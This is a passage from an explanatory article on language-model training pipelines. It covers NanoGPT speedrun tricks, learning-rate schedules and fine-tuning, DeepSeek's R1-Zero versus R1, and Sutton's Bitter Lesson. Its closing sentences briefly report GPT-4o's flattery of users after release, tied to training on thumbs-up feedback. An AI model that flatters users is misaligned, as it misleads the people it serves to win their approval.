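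Most of the tricks behind these records could be removed if speed didn't matter, which fits Karpathy's word "efficiency". In *modded nanogpt remixed*, a fairly standard network reached the same loss in 10 minutes 15 seconds with Adam. With Muon, an optimizer that came out of the speed run, it took 6 minutes 7 seconds, about four times as long as the March record. Many small changes make up the difference. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes 16 of them, each saving about half a second to four seconds, that cut the record from 3 minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds in 2025.

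The program could also stay fairly short because other people wrote the difficult parts. For example, one contributor made training 30% faster mostly by adopting FlexAttention, then a new part of PyTorch.

Muon has since been used in much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, but other improvements may not transfer. METR warns that training 124 million weights probably differs a lot from training more than 100 billion, and Karpathy concluded from his work on nanochat that settings tuned on small models have to be rechecked at the intended size. A test on a small network would also understate the need for software that uses the chips more efficiently. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* attributes only a factor of about 1.1 in the speed run to improvements that didn't reduce the number of operations, but notes that much of this work exists to make larger models possible.

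The speed run also shows that people can miss bugs even in a short program. METR reports that Station, an AI system, discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting called window_size. Human contributors had missed the bug for months, even though they were searching the same program for ways to make it faster.

### A phase that helped only until the next stage

Developers can keep a harmful part of the pipeline because they test it too early. Most lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, since this reduces the loss. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights trained at a constant rate after a short warm-up with others trained using three standard ways of lowering the rate. They then fine-tuned every model on the same demonstrations,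 searching separately for the best fine-tuning rate for each.

The table compares the constant rate with the best standard schedule on each measure:

| Weights | Loss after pre-training | Benchmarks after pre-training | Benchmarks after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.071 higher | 1.7 points lower | 0.3 points higher |
| 8 billion | 0.127 higher | 0.8 points lower | 1.1 points higher |

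A developer who chose the best model at the end of pre-training would have kept the falling learning rate and ended up with a slightly worse model after fine-tuning. When Yano and colleagues added mid-training, keeping the rate constant through both stages again gave the best results after fine-tuning, by 0.8 and 1.1 points. They found that a falling rate leaves the weights where changing them raises the loss more sharply, which may make later training less effective.

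These gains are small, cover only three benchmarks, and come from models that weren't trained with reinforcement learning. Still, they suggest one way that pipelines could accumulate parts they don't need. If a separate team manages each stage and keeps whatever improves that stage's scores, nobody may notice when a part makes the final model worse.

### R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek made a much larger cut in 2025. It trained R1-Zero by going straight from the pre-trained DeepSeek-V3 to reinforcement learning, using programs that checked the answer and its format. R1 itself went through two rounds of fine-tuning, each followed by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's paper on R1, in the version that *Nature* published in September 2025, gives scores for both:

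| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, advanced science questions | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval, following precise instructions | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, answers compared by a model judge | 24.7 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero, the model trained with the short recipe, nearly matched R1 in mathematics and did better in science, but it was far worse at following instructions. Its reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, even though this slightly reduced the model's scores.

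Not every extra stage improved every score. The first round of fine-tuning raised the IF-Eval score to 71.7 but left the mathematics score at 59.0, well below R1-Zero's. The reinforcement learning that followed brought mathematics back up to 74.0, partly repairing a weakness that came with the fine-tuning.

Comparing R1-Zero with R1 doesn't isolate the effect of removing stages, because R1 also used more data and computation after pre-training. R1-Zero also kept pre-training, the most expensive part of the pipeline. Raschka cites estimates of about 5 million dollars for training DeepSeek-V3 and 294,000 dollars for turning it into R1. Lambert and Timbers note that DeepSeek used R1-Zero to supply early examples of reasoning for R1, so R1-Zero was also part of the longer recipe.

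DeepSeek tried reward models that score each step of an argument but left them out of its pipeline. According to a passage that Raschka quotes, their benefits were too small to justify the extra computation. DeepSeek may still reverse that decision. Raschka cites DeepSeekMath-V2, from later in 2025, as a sign that scoring a model's explanations will become more common.

### The Bitter Lesson

R1-Zero's mathematics score fits an argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton observes that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into AI systems, which helps at first, but general methods that can use more computation eventually do better. He names two such methods, search and learning. In chess, programs that searched huge numbers of moves beat programs designed around human strategy, and he describes similar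 results in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. If he is right, developers will eventually replace handwritten filters and specialised stages with simpler methods, and today's pipelines make language models look more complicated than they need to be.

Post-training has mostly become more complex so far. Lambert and Timbers list one round of fine-tuning and one method of reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, six specialist models for V3.2 a year later, and more than ten for V4 in April 2026. Kimi K2.5 is one exception, for which they list only fine-tuning on text followed by reinforcement learning on text and images together. But Raschka attributes much of the progress in 2025 to better pipelines and to extra computation when a model answers.

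Sutton's supporters could fairly reply that he predicted temporary gains from specialised designs. But that prediction makes his argument hard to test over a few years, because both growing complexity and simplification would fit it.

General methods can also produce complicated programs. Recursive's system searches for better training programs by proposing a change, running an experiment and using the result to choose the next change. In one test, each program had five minutes to train a small model on a single GPU. The system lowered the model's error from 1.059 to 0.9344 bits per byte of text when it started from a plain Transformer, and reached 0.9109 when it started from a program that people had already improved. Recursive attributes its best results to a combination of changes, including ones to the network's design, attention, optimizer and compiler settings.

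Even if learning replaces handwritten parts, an inspector may have more to examine. A trained classifier can replace a long list of filtering rules, but the inspector then has to find out what the classifier rejects.

### Speed, capability and behaviour

Parts that only save time are the easiest to test, because developers are trying to improve a single number and can repeat the comparison with few resources. According to Karpathy's README, nanochat gives nearly identical results on one GPU and on eight, but takes eight times as long on one. A model too large to fit on one GPU can't be trained without the code that divides the work among GPUs.

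To test whether a part of the pipeline makes a model more capable, developers mostly compare small models and extrapolate. Reflection tested its quality classifier this way, and the K2 Team tested its mixtures of text. If the K2 Team's forecasts are right, a test on small models alone would have led it to drop the better mixture. DeepSeek used a full-size model in its comparison, but it changed several stages and their data at once.

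The parts that make a model's behaviour acceptable are harder to judge, because ordinary benchmarks may not measure their effect. The K2 Team's training against repetitive loops left benchmark scores about the same, so anyone judging by those scores alone would have concluded that it was unnecessary. The step that removes benchmark questions from the training text could even look harmful, because leaving them in may raise the scores.

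Much of the evidence about behaviour therefore comes from failures after release, such as GPT-4o's flattery. OpenAI would have needed a test for flattery before it could measure the effect of the thumbs-up signal by removing it from training.
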